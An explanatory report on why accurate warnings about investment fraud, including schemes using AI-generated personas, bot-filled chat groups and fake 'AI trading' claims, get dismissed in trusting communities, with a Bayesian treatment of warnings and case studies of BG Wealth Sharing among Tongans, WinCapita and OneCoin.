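# Why accurate warnings about AI deception get dismissed within trusting peer groups

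## What counts as a dismissed warning

Many frauds reach people through someone they already trust, such as a relative, a fellow churchgoer or a friend in a chat group. Sometimes another member or relative recognises the fraud and says so, but the others go on paying. Psychologists, regulators and fraud researchers have studied parts of this pattern, mostly separately. In a survey of 5,173 US adults, 6 percent said they had been scammed in 2025, which implies about 15 million people, according to Ash in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, collected 13,082 Reddit posts about scams on older people, and family members had detected the scam in 74.4 percent of them.

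A group dismisses a warning when its members carry on as though nobody had given it. The warning may be true or false.

### Terms

A peer group is a set of people who know or identify with one another and rely on each other's word. The Tongan communities where the BG Wealth Sharing scheme spread in 2025 and 2026 are an example.

A warner is a group member, or a member's relative, who says that a belief the group shares is false. The Chinese half of Wang and colleagues' material, gathered from the forum Baidu Tieba, includes a grandchild who had recovered more than 100,000 yuan from the organisers of fraudulent health lectures but could not stop their grandfather from finding new ones to attend.

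Affinity fraud is investment fraud that spreads through a shared identity such as religion, ethnicity or occupation. According to an *Investor Alert* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator, the promoter belongs to the group or pretends to, and often enlists its respected leaders, who may sincerely believe in the investment. In one SEC case, a Miami property developer raised $135 million from more than 400 investors, most of them from South Florida's Cuban exile community.

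A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with the money of later ones. Tom's Hardware's *Crypto bro faces 280 years in prison for defrauding investors* describes a businessman whom an American jury convicted of running a $24 million Ponzi scheme. He promised returns of up to 30 percent a year from an "AI supercomputer" that would mine cryptocurrency. Until such a scheme runs short of recruits, its early investors do receive money, and they can truthfully tell their friends so.

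AI-enabled deception is deception by people who use AI to fabricate faces, voices, messages or group members, or who falsely claim that an AI earns the returns, even if no AI is running. Romero (2026) reports in *Fake signals, frozen accounts* on a lawsuit in which the SEC alleges that two shell entities impersonated advisers at real firms and used WhatsApp groups to draw more than 300 investors into a fake AI trading platform, where they lost $12.5 million.

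### Where a warning fails

Researchers who study hurricanes and floods have long divided the public's response to a warning into steps. In Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen's 1990 sequence, summarised in UCAR's *Social Context*, people hear a warning, understand it, believe it, accept that it applies to them and decide what to do. Many also look for confirmation, typically from friends and relatives, who in an affinity fraud may have invested too.

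Agencies issue official warnings as part of their job, but in a family or a congregation somebody has to choose to speak, so a warning can fail because nobody gives it. If somebody does speak, the others may not hear the warning, may not believe it, or may believe it and do nothing.

Warnings that nobody voices are the hardest to count. AARP, an American organisation for older people, found that 43 percent of adults who had experienced fraud warned family or friends, while 73 percent contacted their bank or another financial institution. Those adults knew they had been defrauded. Someone who only has a bad feeling about a cousin's investment has less evidence and more to lose by being wrong, so the share who speak up is probably lower. Speaking up can also expose the speaker. *When Suspicion Becomes Detection* (Amirkhani, Krüger and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 victims of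 romance scams in Iran, where the law prohibits premarital relationships. A victim there who asks a relative whether an online partner seems genuine has to admit to the relationship first.

A warning may be voiced and still never reach the people at risk. Eli and Kaitlyn Regalado, a Colorado couple, raised more than $3 million by selling a cryptocurrency called INDXcoin to more than 500 people, largely through family, friends and evangelical Christian contacts, before it collapsed in 2023. Type Investigations' *God told them to sell crypto. Their investors lost everything* (2026) documents several early warnings. An investor who worked as a financial consultant emailed the couple that the project was "seriously undercapitalized". Dan Wheeler, a crypto influencer who advised them, says he repeatedly told Eli Regalado that they needed hundreds of millions of dollars to back the coin's stated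 value. Both men took their doubts to the people selling the coin, who had the least reason to pass them on. When a security audit gave the coin's software 5.4 out of 10, Eli Regalado announced that it had "passed with flying colors". A judge in a civil case later found that the couple had misled investors and ordered them to pay nearly $3.4 million. The couple deny running a scam and are appealing, and a criminal case is pending.

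Families describe disbelief more often than any other failure. Among the 3,979 Reddit posts in which Wang and colleagues could identify the older person's reaction, 68.0 percent recorded resistance or continued involvement, and 45.1 percent recorded a flat denial or a defence of the scammer. The rate was 90.7 percent for romance scams and 86.3 percent for investment scams, but 28.2 percent for phishing and account takeovers, in which scammers seldom court the victim for long. Many of the same family habits of trust and quarrelling must be present in all these categories, so the difference suggests that the scammer's relationship with the victim matters a good deal. Disbelief can also be limited to the case at hand. The grandfather with the health lectures conceded that his grandchild had been right about the earlier ones but insisted that the latest was honest. In Mileti and Sorensen's terms,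 he believed the warning but did not accept that it applied to him.

Finally, people may believe a warning and do nothing about it. When one older woman was told that her online partner was a fraud, she got angry and said that even so, he talked kindly to her. Another family spent a whole day persuading a grandmother to return an oxygen machine, but one phone call from the great-aunt who had introduced the seller changed her mind. Even among Reddit posts in which the older person accepted the warning, only 33.3 percent mentioned that the family had locked accounts or changed passwords, although some families may have done so without mentioning it. From the outside, it is difficult to tell whether someone believed a warning and didn't act on it or only pretended to believe it. One relative wrote, "She'll act like she believes us and then go right back to the scammer", which could describe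 either.

### Evidence and belonging

How a listener takes a warning depends partly on what the rest of the group thinks. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two ways a group can sway someone. Under informational influence, people agree because they take others' views as evidence. Under normative influence, they agree to meet others' expectations and so avoid the social consequences of disagreeing.

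A Baidu Tieba user who distrusted an investment scheme began to waver when a mother-in-law reported that she had withdrawn her full 100,000 yuan within ten months and still held credits. This is informational influence. The user was not foolish to waver, although a Ponzi scheme would have produced the same report. A churchgoer who is privately sure that the scheme is a fraud but praises it at lunch to avoid shaming the pastor is yielding to normative influence.

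Normative and informational influence usually occur together, and Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them. Their students judged the lengths of lines after seeing wrong answers that they believed came from three other participants. Everyone answered anonymously, by pressing a button behind a partition. Students who were told they belonged to a team competing for theatre tickets gave the same wrong answers as the others 12.47 times on average, against 5.92 times for students who had no team. The conditions had only 15 and 13 students, so the exact ratio deserves little weight, but seven of the 15 team members spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the others and none of the 13 did. The team members were strangers. In a real peer group, Deutsch and Gerard expected informational influence to be stronger as well, because members know from experience how reliable the others are and trust their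 motives.

The distinction matters to someone giving a warning because the remedies differ. Audited accounts might persuade a listener who thinks that eight relatives cannot all be wrong, but they will do little for one who already suspects the relatives are wrong and dreads confronting them.

### How far a warning should move a listener

A warning is evidence, and Bayes's rule gives the weight it deserves. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 that a scheme is a fraud mean one chance of fraud for every nine that it is sound, or a probability of 10 percent.

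Write F for "the scheme is a fraud", S for "the scheme is sound" and W for "this person warns against it". After the warning, the probability of fraud is P(W given F) × P(F) / P(W), and the probability that the scheme is sound is P(W given S) × P(S) / P(W). Dividing the first expression by the second cancels P(W) and leaves:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds of fraud before the warning, and the posterior odds are those after it. The likelihood ratio, P(W given F) / P(W given S), is how many times more probable the warning is if the scheme is a fraud than if it is sound.

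Suppose a member puts the odds of fraud at 1 to 9, and a cousin objects. The cousin objects to 60 percent of frauds and 20 percent of sound investments, so the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. The odds of fraud rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. The member should worry much more but still think the scheme is probably sound. If a second person with the same record looks into it independently and also objects, the probability rises to 50 percent. If the second person is only repeating what the cousin said, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The likelihood ratio is also 1 for a cousin who objects to every investment.

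Engineers who design alarms use different names for the same quantities. Paté-Cornell's *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* describes warning systems by their false-negative and false-positive rates, which for the cousin are 40 percent and 20 percent. To interpret a warning from the cousin, one has to combine both rates with the base rate of real trouble.

### The selection problem

In nearly all the known stories of dismissed warnings, the warner was right and the group lost its money, which is how the stories came to be known. They cannot show how often groups heed warnings, or how often the warnings they dismissed were wrong.

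Counting only the warnings that come to light after a fraud collapses can make an unreliable source look accurate. Suppose a community is offered 100 investments over the years, 10 of them frauds. One member's cousin warns against 6 of the frauds and 18 of the sound investments, and the community ignores all 24 warnings. When the 10 frauds collapse, a journalist investigates them and finds six cases in which the cousin was right and nobody listened. No journalist investigates the 18 sound investments, which kept paying. The public record therefore includes only the cousin's six correct warnings, although 18 of the 24 were wrong.

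Successful warnings also go unnoticed. *Born to warn*, a KCSI essay on intelligence services, describes how a warning that prevents a threat can make it seem that the threat never existed. Many failures go unreported too. The SEC notes that victims of affinity fraud often try to settle the matter within the group instead of going to the authorities, and Gallup found that only 13 percent of scams were reported to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement.

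The figure of 68.0 percent that Wang and colleagues report for resistance may be too high. Of their 13,082 Reddit posts, 10,401 were requests for help or attempts to solve a problem, and a daughter whose father listened to her the first time has little reason to post.

Other samples look more hopeful. *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam, including people who lost nothing. Of those who engaged with the scammer, 20 percent said an organisation such as a bank had intervened or tried to, and 51 percent of that group kept their money. People who engaged and discussed the offer with nobody were more likely to lose money, though perhaps those who asked around already had doubts. The survey is a poor guide to investment groups, since investment fraud made up less than 2 percent of its cases. It also provides no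 evidence on false alarms, because everyone in it was reporting a scam.

### Good and bad dismissal

A community that heeded every warning from the cousin would avoid 6 frauds and turn down 18 sound investments. It would do worse if it heeded everyone, because any member could then veto anything. Professionals face the same difficulty. In *Book review* (2018), which discusses *Warnings* by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, the blogger Bayesian Investor, who invests for a living, reports ignoring most people who predict that a particular company will fail. Thousands of competent people make such predictions, and the blogger sees too little difference between those who turn out to be right and those who turn out to be wrong. When the blogger applied the book's checklist to Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous Ponzi scheme, the warnings about him ranked as a somewhat low priority.

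A false alarm costs the group whatever it gives up by heeding the warning. Suppose a member can invest $1,000, and will gain $200 if the scheme is sound and lose everything if it is a fraud. Investing breaks even when the odds of fraud are 200 to 1,000, or 1 to 5. Before the cousin spoke, the odds were 1 to 9, so investing made sense. Afterwards they are 1 to 3, so the member should stay out while still thinking the scheme is probably sound. A listener who heeds only convincing warnings will therefore dismiss too many. If the scheme promises to double the money, the break-even odds rise to 1 to 1 and the same warning is no longer enough, provided the member takes the promise at face value. The SEC advises against doing so, because it counts promises of quick, high profits as a classic sign of fraud. Such a promise should therefore raise the odds of fraud before anyone has objected.

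Dismissal is reasonable when the reasons for it bear on whether the scheme is sound. A group may know that the warner objects to everything, or may have checked the specific complaint and found it mistaken. Clarke's test, as MIT News reported it, is whether the warner has handed the evidence to others and invited them to prove it wrong. Dismissal is bad when the group would have the same reasons even if the scheme were a fraud, such as the warner's tone or loyalty to whoever introduced the investment. Debbie Bonilla, a retired pharmacy technician who put $70,000 into INDXcoin with her husband, said she had not expected the foul play found in other cryptocurrencies because this one was a "God-driven vehicle". An honest or a dishonest promoter could have described it that way.

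## One case in full: BG Wealth Sharing in Tongan communities, 2025 to 2026

BG Wealth Sharing was an investment scheme that spread among Tongans in Tonga, New Zealand, Australia and the United States until it collapsed in late April 2026. Members believed they were trading cryptocurrency on a platform called DSJ Exchange. Tonga's central bank publicly called it a scam about four months before the collapse, but promoters kept recruiting. The main records are regulators' notices and reporting by Kaniva News, a Tongan news site that has covered such schemes since 2009. The SEC sued the companies behind BG Wealth and DSJ Exchange on 29 October 2026. No court has ruled on the case, so the SEC's claims are allegations, and some of the state orders rest on preliminary findings.

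### HyperFund, 2021 to 2023

Many Tongans had already lived through a similar scheme, HyperFund, which promised steady returns from cryptocurrency. US prosecutors call it a $1.8 billion fraud. Setaita Folau Tānaki, a Tongan promoter in the United States, recruited for it at meetings and on Facebook livestreams. Kaniva News, which followed the scheme from 2021, reports that critics objected on social media and that several people confronted Tānaki at the meetings. They accused her of pushing a pyramid scheme and of urging others to invest so that she could keep her place at the top.

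Tānaki and her supporters dismissed the criticism. "I am withdrawing $200 a day," she told followers in a livestream. This did not answer the accusation, since the people at the top of a pyramid scheme are the ones who get paid. An onlooker might still have found it convincing, because her figure was more concrete than her critics' suspicion about her motives.

By early 2023 withdrawals had stalled, and Tānaki told investors in another livestream to stop depositing. She said that many Tongans had put in more than $100,000 each and that the operators now wanted them to fill in forms before they would consider releasing the money. Her warning could still stop new deposits, but it came too late for people who had already paid.

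Besides HyperFund, promoters had brought Tongans into Validus, which reportedly took in about $200 million before authorities shut it down. The SEC (2023) charged a Californian with raising $11.8 million from more than 1,000 investors, mostly by approaching Tongan Americans, for a scheme called Tongi Tupe that she said ran on a "secret algorithm". By 2025, Tongans had good reason to assume fraud was likely whenever a friend or relative offered extraordinary returns.

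### The offer

BG Wealth called itself "the world's largest hedge fund". It promised returns of "at least 60%" a month with "zero risk", according to the SEC complaint described in *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M* (Romero, 2026). The profits supposedly came from AI-generated trading signals that were 99.6 percent accurate.

Members received the signals as codes in a chat app and pasted them into DSJ Exchange. Each code supposedly let BG Wealth pool the member's money into a large short-term bet on the price of Bitcoin, and DSJ Exchange then showed a profit. The Alberta Securities Commission, a Canadian provincial regulator, has found no evidence of any legitimate trading (*ASC issues cease-and-desist letters to prevent further harm to victims*, 2026). If that is right, the profits members saw were invented.

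At 60 percent a month, money grows about 281-fold in a year (1.6 to the power of 12). A member who put in $500 and left the gains invested would have about $140,000. A firm that could earn this would have little need for members' deposits, since $1 million of its own would become $281 million in the same year.

Members could also earn by recruiting. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Public Notice No. 7 of 2026* (2026) describes seven ranks of promoter, with commissions on recruits' deposits and two extra signal codes for each investor enrolled. The SEC alleges that rewards ran through 12 levels of recruits and that about 5,000 investors were below one Californian promoter.

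Promoters told one audience that anyone who brought in five investors would become a "Team Agent", and would earn more once those five had each brought in five. If everybody did this, the eighth round of recruits would number 390,625, more than three times the population of Tonga. The scheme therefore had to run out of recruits. Long before that, a promoter who heeded a warning would have to give up income as well as admit a mistake.

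### Professor Stephen Beard

The man who sent the signals called himself Professor Stephen Beard. Kaniva News' *Fake 'Professor' frontman signals end of BG Wealth Sharing in farewell message* recounts that Tongan promoters argued the scheme must be legitimate because a professor ran it. The SEC alleges that the name is an assumed identity. Utah's securities regulators looked into a claim that Beard had worked at the International Monetary Fund and found no such person with a verifiable link to it.

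Accounts differ on how the operators produced Beard. Kaniva News reports a belief that they either created the character with AI or had an actor follow scripts. *BG Wealth Sharing securities fraud C&D from Utah* (2026), published by BehindMLM, a website that campaigns against such schemes, describes an actor behind an AI avatar. Either way, members saw and heard a professor on video. A sceptical relative who searched for Beard's career would have found nothing, but that would have been a weak argument to someone who had watched him speak the night before.

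### Recruitment among Tongans

Indian Weekender's *Tonga and NZ authorities warn communities about spreading Ponzi scheme* relays a report by the New Zealand broadcaster 1News that the scheme spread from Tongan communities in the United States to Tonga and then to New Zealand. It spread through friends, relatives and church networks. Promoters posted the company's logo on Facebook and advertised Zoom sessions for Tongan and Samoan audiences. One Tongan-run Facebook group dedicated to the scheme gathered several thousand members.

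New recruits joined chat groups on WhatsApp, Viber or BonChat, led by a "professor" and an assistant. These groups looked popular but consisted mostly of bots, according to the Financial Markets Authority's *High risk scam targeting communities in Tonga and in New Zealand* (2026). So a Tongan recruit could hear from a real cousin who had invested, then join a group of apparent strangers who agreed. The operators also let early recruits make small withdrawals.

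On 27 February 2026 a promoter announced on Facebook that a "leadership team" would hold a meeting that day in Haʻateiho, a village in Tonga. Kaniva News reported that she told viewers in Tongan that a single investment would keep growing "until the end of time". Another post listed a church hall as the venue. Promoters of OneCoin, a fake cryptocurrency, had earlier worked through churches in Samoa. People who came may have taken the venue as a sign that the church's leaders endorsed the scheme, although it does not show that they did.

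### Warnings from outside

The National Reserve Bank of Tonga, the country's central bank, issued its first warning in December 2025, according to Kaniva News' *BG Wealth Sharing declared a scam by Tonga's National Bank* (2025). The bank said that the platform displayed fabricated profits and that victims who tried to withdraw their earnings would be told to pay extra fees or taxes. Members could later check the prediction about withdrawals, which came true in April.

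On 9 February 2026 Tonga's central bank issued a joint warning with the Financial Markets Authority, New Zealand's financial regulator. The authority had linked 813 websites and 30 entities to a wider scam, and BG Wealth was its current version. The central bank's governor, Tatafu Moeaki, asked Tongans to share the warning immediately with any relatives or friends they knew were already involved. The regulators needed somebody in the family to pass the warning on to members who did not read official notices.

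The Haʻateiho meeting came less than three weeks later. Over the following weekend, videos on Facebook showed a mostly female audience listening to a woman who seemed to be promoting the scheme. In early March, Tonga Police warned that promoting it was an offence, Kaniva News reported. The threat was credible because in 2022 the Supreme Court in Nukuʻalofa had ordered two promoters of another pyramid scheme, one of them a police officer, to pay $4,000 each or go to prison. But the police said that donating to or financing such a scheme was also an offence. That may have deterred some people from joining and given those who had already paid a reason to tell nobody.

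Regulators elsewhere also issued warnings. Britain's financial regulator named BG Wealth as an unauthorised firm in May 2025, and Alberta's placed it on a caution list in January 2026. Utah's regulators issued an alert on 10 March and told a married couple who promoted the scheme there that they were under investigation. On 13 April the couple still held an event in Salt Lake City that reportedly drew 2,300 people and included a virtual presentation by Beard. One of them later told the regulators, without admitting wrongdoing, that the activity had stopped.

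The SEC counts at least seven foreign regulators that issued public warnings and seven US states that issued cease-and-desist orders. These totals overstate what members had heard before the collapse, because several state orders, including Washington's, Utah's and Texas's, came afterward, in May and June.

### Warnings from inside

Far fewer records exist of members or relatives who spoke up. The clearest example is Tioly Fatukala, a community member in Auckland who had exposed earlier scams against Tongans. She told 1News that many cases stayed hidden because "families are doing it quietly". If so, sceptical relatives may not have known there was anything to warn about. But the scheme rewarded members for recruiting, so perhaps they talked freely to likely recruits and avoided relatives who would object.

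Fatukala received abuse for her own warnings. "I've got one lady in Tonga swearing and cussing at me," she said. The woman also told her to shut up. One hostile caller or commenter is thin evidence of how the community treated critics, but the incident does show what someone with less experience of exposing scams might have expected for speaking up.

Kaniva News falls between the two kinds of warner. It is a Tongan outlet writing for Tongans, but its reporters were not telling a relative that a particular payment was a mistake. The site reports that some Tongan participants kept promoting the scheme on social media despite its coverage and the official warnings, and firmly denied that BG Wealth was a Ponzi scheme.

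### The replies

A fuller list of replies comes from *Richard & Sumana Chea* (2026), an article named after the Utah couple. Its author, a campaigner who investigated the scheme and spoke to its promoters and members, is an interested witness, and describes promoters in general and not Tongans in particular. According to the article, promoters and supporters told critics that they:

- did not understand the opportunity, or, if they were regulators, did not understand cryptocurrency
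- were spreading fear or misinformation
- were being negative, a charge that victims of the scheme heard too
- were attacking something that helped ordinary people
- should focus on results and look at their account balances

Most of these replies are about the critic and have no bearing on whether the scheme was sound. A promoter who used them before any critic appeared would have been practicing pre-emptive discrediting, which means telling members that critics will come and why to ignore them. Only the last reply is about the scheme, and it directs members to figures the operators controlled.

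### The proofs

The best record of what promoters told an audience comes from a presentation to 40 to 50 people at a public library in Waianae, Hawaii, on 9 April 2026. According to the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Preliminary Order to Cease and Desist* (2026), one promoter said she had invested $780 in October 2025 and earned between $6,000 and $7,000, and she shared testimonials from her family. A second promoter said she had withdrawn over $300,000, made $17,500 a day and would give $100 to anyone who joined that night with $500. She said she had started in February 2025, two months before BG Wealth Sharing Ltd became a Colorado company, although the scheme may have run earlier under another name.

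Other proofs circulated online or hung on the wall of the office that the Utah couple opened. None of them ruled out a fraud.

| What promoters showed | What it was worth |
|---|---|
| Their own withdrawals | They fit a Ponzi scheme too. The SEC alleges that investors as a group got back at most $25 million of more than $130 million, as Romero reports. |
| Balances in the app | The Alberta Securities Commission believes that they were fake. |
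| Relatives' testimonials | The relatives had seen the same app and the same early payouts, so they added little independent evidence. |
| A Colorado company registration | It shows that somebody filed papers. Washington State's regulator found that the addresses on them did not appear to be real places of business. |
| Certificates with the SEC's seal | The SEC alleges that the companies fabricated them. |
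| A large event and a staffed office | They show that promoters could attract a crowd and rent a room. |

Filings on the SEC's own website were harder to dispute. Investment advisers in the United States describe themselves to the SEC on Form ADV, and some who are exempt from registering still have to file part of it. A company that sells securities under an exemption files a notice called Form D. BG Wealth filed a Form ADV, and DSJ Exchange filed a Form D for a supposed $100 million offering. Both filings were genuine in the sense that the SEC had received them. The SEC alleges that the companies then directed investors to its public databases to confirm that the companies were licensed.

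Neither form is a licence. The Washington State Department of Financial Institutions' *Alleged investment group BG Wealth Sharing LTD* (2026), first published on 10 April, explains that the SEC does not validate Form D notices and does not regularly examine exempt advisers. A careful member who distrusted a certificate and looked the company up on the regulator's website, as investors are often told to do, would have found it there. Unless the member knew that an "exempt reporting adviser" is by definition unregistered, that listing could, within a minute, make a correct warning that the company wasn't registered with the SEC look false.

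Some details were easier to catch. The SEC alleges that the auditor named in BG Wealth's filing appeared in no public registry of accounting firms, that its main office was a virtual mailbox and that its American phone number was disconnected. *Crypto scammers used SEC's website to lure investors* (Adejumo, 2026) reports that the SEC had removed the filings by 1 November 2026. The SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026), published in August, announced charges against 38 other entities accused of using false filings to pass as legitimate advisers.

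### Collapse and relaunch

In late April 2026, people linked to the platform tried to move more than $92 million in cryptocurrency, according to ZachXBT, a blockchain investigator who helped trace and halt the transfers. Kaniva News' *BG Wealth* reports that American authorities froze more than $41 million and seized the BG Wealth website. The SEC alleges that the supposed founder blamed a "Chinese hacker" and told investors to stay calm.

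Around the same time, the operators demanded 12 percent of each member's account balance, a payment many members knew as a "tax". Kaniva News reported that the stated reason was a coming public listing, while the Washington State Department of Financial Institutions (2026) described a supposed regulatory audit. Members had to pay real money on fictitious balances, so someone whose app showed $50,000 would have owed $6,000, perhaps more than the original deposit. People who paid either could not withdraw or got back less than they had put in. One investor withdrew $1,000 after paying $2,000.

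Some leading Tongan promoters went silent after the seizure. Others kept circulating a Colorado registration document as proof of legitimacy for days, although Washington's regulator had already discredited it. Then Beard, an invented professor, posted a farewell on BonChat, urging members to keep warm and not catch a cold. A participant who had promoted the scheme told Kaniva News that this was the first time Beard had admitted it was a scam. "It is over—no more," the participant said. The messages quoted contain no such admission, but the farewell apparently convinced this promoter after months of statements from central banks and police had not.

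Members soon heard that they could recover their money by paying a fee to move to a new platform, HQI Exchange. Washington's regulator warned about it on 15 May and heard of demands for $100 or $1,000. Kaniva News (2026) passed the warning on to Tongan investors. According to BehindMLM, HQI Exchange stopped withdrawals on 31 May. By then, according to Kaniva News' *'Swift Wave Global' emerges after BG Wealth collapse leaves Tongans reeling* (2026), a Tongan promoter was recommending another scheme, Swift Wave Global, and associating it favourably with BG Wealth. New Zealand's regulator had linked both schemes to the same network.

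### How many paid, and how many listened

Estimates of the scheme's size differ, partly because they measure different things. ZachXBT estimated losses of more than $150 million. The SEC alleges that the companies collected more than $130 million from more than 223,000 blockchain addresses between March and mid-June 2026 alone, with losses above $100 million. That is about $580 per address, close to the $500 minimum investment, though one person can use several addresses. The participant who spoke to Kaniva News guessed that 900,000 people worldwide had taken part, while the SEC refers to tens of thousands of investors. Washington's alert listed a total loss of $12,541, so anyone who judged the danger by that figure would have badly underestimated it.

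These totals are worldwide or American, so they don't measure how much Tongans lost. The Facebook group's membership count, several thousand, doesn't measure it either, because such a group can include people who never invested, critics who joined to watch and perhaps fake accounts.

It is also unknown how many people heeded the warnings. Promoters defied the central bank on public livestreams, but a family that read the notice in December and kept its savings in the bank would have left no public record. The HyperFund episode doesn't show that Tongans failed to learn from experience, either. Those who lost money in 2023 may have refused in 2025, while promoters recruited people who had escaped losses the first time. To find out, a researcher would have to survey Tongan households, including those that turned the offer down, and ask who had approached them, who had warned them and what they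 did next.

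## How fraud travels along trusted ties

People who recruit for a Ponzi scheme often believe in it themselves. Debbie Bonilla and her husband, Jose, first heard of INDXcoin from a minister's family, friends of theirs who already owned some. "We just trusted that their judgment was good," Jose Bonilla told Type Investigations. Anyone who wanted to warn the Bonillas would have had to contradict people who were probably honest, and the couple might have taken a warning that the coin was worthless as an accusation that their minister was a crook.

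### The sincere endorser

A friend who reports a payout has seen money arrive in an account but does not know where it came from. The friend's honesty is therefore good evidence that the money arrived, but no evidence that trading earned it.

Suppose a promoter promises 20 percent a month on a stake of $1,000 and invests none of the money. Four people join in the first month. They each receive their $200 on time and tell their relatives. Eight more people join, then another sixteen.

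| Month | New members | Paid in | Paid out | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| 2 | 8 | $8,000 | $800 | $11,200 |
| 3 | 16 | $16,000 | $2,400 | $24,800 |
| 4 | 0 | $0 | $5,600 | $19,200 |

By month 4, all 28 members can truthfully say the scheme pays what it promised, although the promoter has only returned $8,800 of their own $28,000. If nobody else joins and the promoter takes nothing, the payments continue through month 7 and then stop. The first four members will have gained $200 each, and the last sixteen will have lost $200 each.

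Reports of payouts are evidence against the crudest frauds, which pay nobody. But a young Ponzi scheme also pays investors, so these reports don't distinguish it from a sound investment, however many members repeat them.

### WinCapita

The best evidence on how such reports spread comes from Finland. Hannu Kailajärvi ran an investment club called WinCapita from 2003 until March 2008, claiming to profit from betting on horses and later from currency trading. More than 10,000 people, about 0.2 percent of the population, joined and paid in over 100 million euros. Each needed an invitation from a member who knew them personally. Rantala used police interviews to work out who had invited whom for more than 5,000 members in *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* (2016, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2019).

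Members had to leave their money in for six months before withdrawing any. The median recruit joined seven months after the person who invited them, which suggests that people tended to recruit once they had profits to talk about. Some of those profits existed only on the club's website, since only 26.5 percent of members ever withdrew money. Recruiters received a fifth of the profits credited to the people they brought in, so they had a motive to exaggerate. Few can have known about the fraud and tried to profit from it, though, because the six-month wait made that risky and Finnish law let the state take their gains even if they had acted in good faith. The police investigation indicated that only Kailajärvi fully understood what the club was.

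Three-quarters of the members recruited nobody. The median recruiter brought in two people, but one brought in 120. To find out how much the prolific recruiters mattered, Rantala simulated networks with the same number of members, share of recruiters and average number of recruits, but without the extreme differences between recruiters. Every member of the real network was within 15 steps of Kailajärvi, while the simulated networks needed 161 steps on average to reach everyone. The most active recruiters were typically men with high incomes who met many people, such as sales representatives, managers and people active in religious communities. A warning that persuaded one of these men early enough might have protected dozens of households, while one that persuaded an ordinary member would probably have protected only one.

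Rantala (2017), in *Keeping Up with the Ponzis*, found that the recruiter had a higher income than the recruit in 61 percent of pairs. People also invested more when their recruiter was richer, older or better educated. The recruiter's income had its largest effect when it was just above the recruit's, so envy may have mattered as well as respect. Rantala also suggests that some members asked themselves whether they trusted the person describing the scheme, instead of the harder question of whether they trusted the scheme.

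On 23 September 2007 a television journalist suggested that WinCapita might be a Ponzi scheme. Many members later told the police that the coverage had strengthened their faith in the club. It carried on with no visible reaction from the authorities, so they concluded that officials must have investigated and found nothing wrong. In fact, the Finnish financial regulator had decided that autumn that it had no supervisory authority over WinCapita. About 26 percent of the members in Rantala's data joined in 2008, during roughly the last two months of the club.

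The police did not record people who turned down an invitation, so the journalist may have deterred many people without this showing in the data.

### How common affinity links are

WinCapita was designed as a private club, whereas Eron Mortgage, a Canadian investment fraud, was a company that dealt with many investors as clients. The criminologists Rebecca Nash, Martin Bouchard and Aili Malm argued in 2013 that the Eron fraud still spread from one victim to the next through trust in family and friends.

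*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) covers 376 Ponzi and pyramid schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The median scheme raised $14.7 million from 150 investors and lasted 3.1 years. SEC documents mentioned family or friends as targets in 10.6 percent of cases, a shared religion in 10.4 percent, a shared ethnicity in 7.2 percent and clients of the promoter's legitimate business in 1.0 percent. They mentioned elderly victims in 17.0 percent.

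Deason and colleagues report that 46.2 percent of the schemes had an affinity link or elderly victims, but this figure is probably too high. It equals the sum of the five category percentages, so it seems to count schemes in two categories twice, and 9.8 percent of schemes were in at least two. Without the double counting, the total would be at most 36.4 percent, and affinity links alone would account for at most 29.2 percent. The true share could still be higher, because the SEC's lawyers may not have mentioned every shared church or family tie.

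Deason and colleagues also used regressions to estimate how each feature of a scheme was associated with its success, holding the other measured features constant. Each additional affinity link was associated with a scheme lasting about 20 percent longer, while schemes that advertised in the mass media were about 40 percent shorter. The abstract suggests that affinity schemes also raised more money, but that association was not statistically significant. The only feature clearly associated with the amount raised was paying recruiters. Schemes that did so raised about 60 percent more.

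Affinity schemes may last longer because members are slow to suspect one of their own, or suspect and say nothing. Or the SEC may simply take longer to hear of a scheme that spreads by conversation. The sample can't separate these explanations, and it leaves out every scheme the SEC never caught.

### OneCoin: endorsers who learned the truth

A recruiter who discovers the fraud is well placed to warn the people they recruited, who have already listened to them once. Jen McAdam, from Glasgow, joined OneCoin in 2016 after a message from a friend. OneCoin claimed to be a cryptocurrency that would overtake Bitcoin, and it took in more than €4 billion. According to the BBC's *Cryptoqueen*, McAdam put in €10,000 and persuaded friends and family to invest €250,000. She earned €3,000 in commission and spent the cash portion on more OneCoin.

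The leader of her WhatsApp group had prepared her for sceptics by telling members that critics were "haters", that they should not believe anything from the "outside world", and that anyone with "any negativity" did not belong in the group.

Late in 2016 a stranger, the Bitcoin enthusiast Timothy Curry, told her over Skype that OneCoin was a scam. They shouted at each other, and she demanded proof. Curry sent her articles and videos for weeks and introduced her to Bjorn Bjercke, a developer who had turned down a job building OneCoin's blockchain. OneCoin had been selling coins for two years without a blockchain, the shared ledger that stops any one person from altering a cryptocurrency's records.

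McAdam spent three months on the material and then asked her own group's leaders whether there was a blockchain. In April 2017 she learned from a voicemail that OneCoin ran on an ordinary database, whose manager could change any entry. Curry's persistence mattered, but so did the question he had given her, because she could put it to people she trusted more than him.

Later that year she joined a webinar that warned others about OneCoin. Three weeks afterwards, according to the UK Anti-SLAPP Coalition's *Jen McAdam*, the law firm Carter-Ruck wrote to her on behalf of OneCoin and its founder, Ruja Ignatova, threatening to sue for defamation. She kept speaking out, and no lawsuit followed. The Next Web's *Victim of $5B OneCoin cryptocurrency scam gets death threats for speaking out* (2019) relayed her account of receiving threats of death and sexual violence from people she believed were OneCoin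 supporters. She went on to run WhatsApp support groups, but their members are investors who already know they were swindled. It is unclear how many believers she persuaded that it was a fraud.

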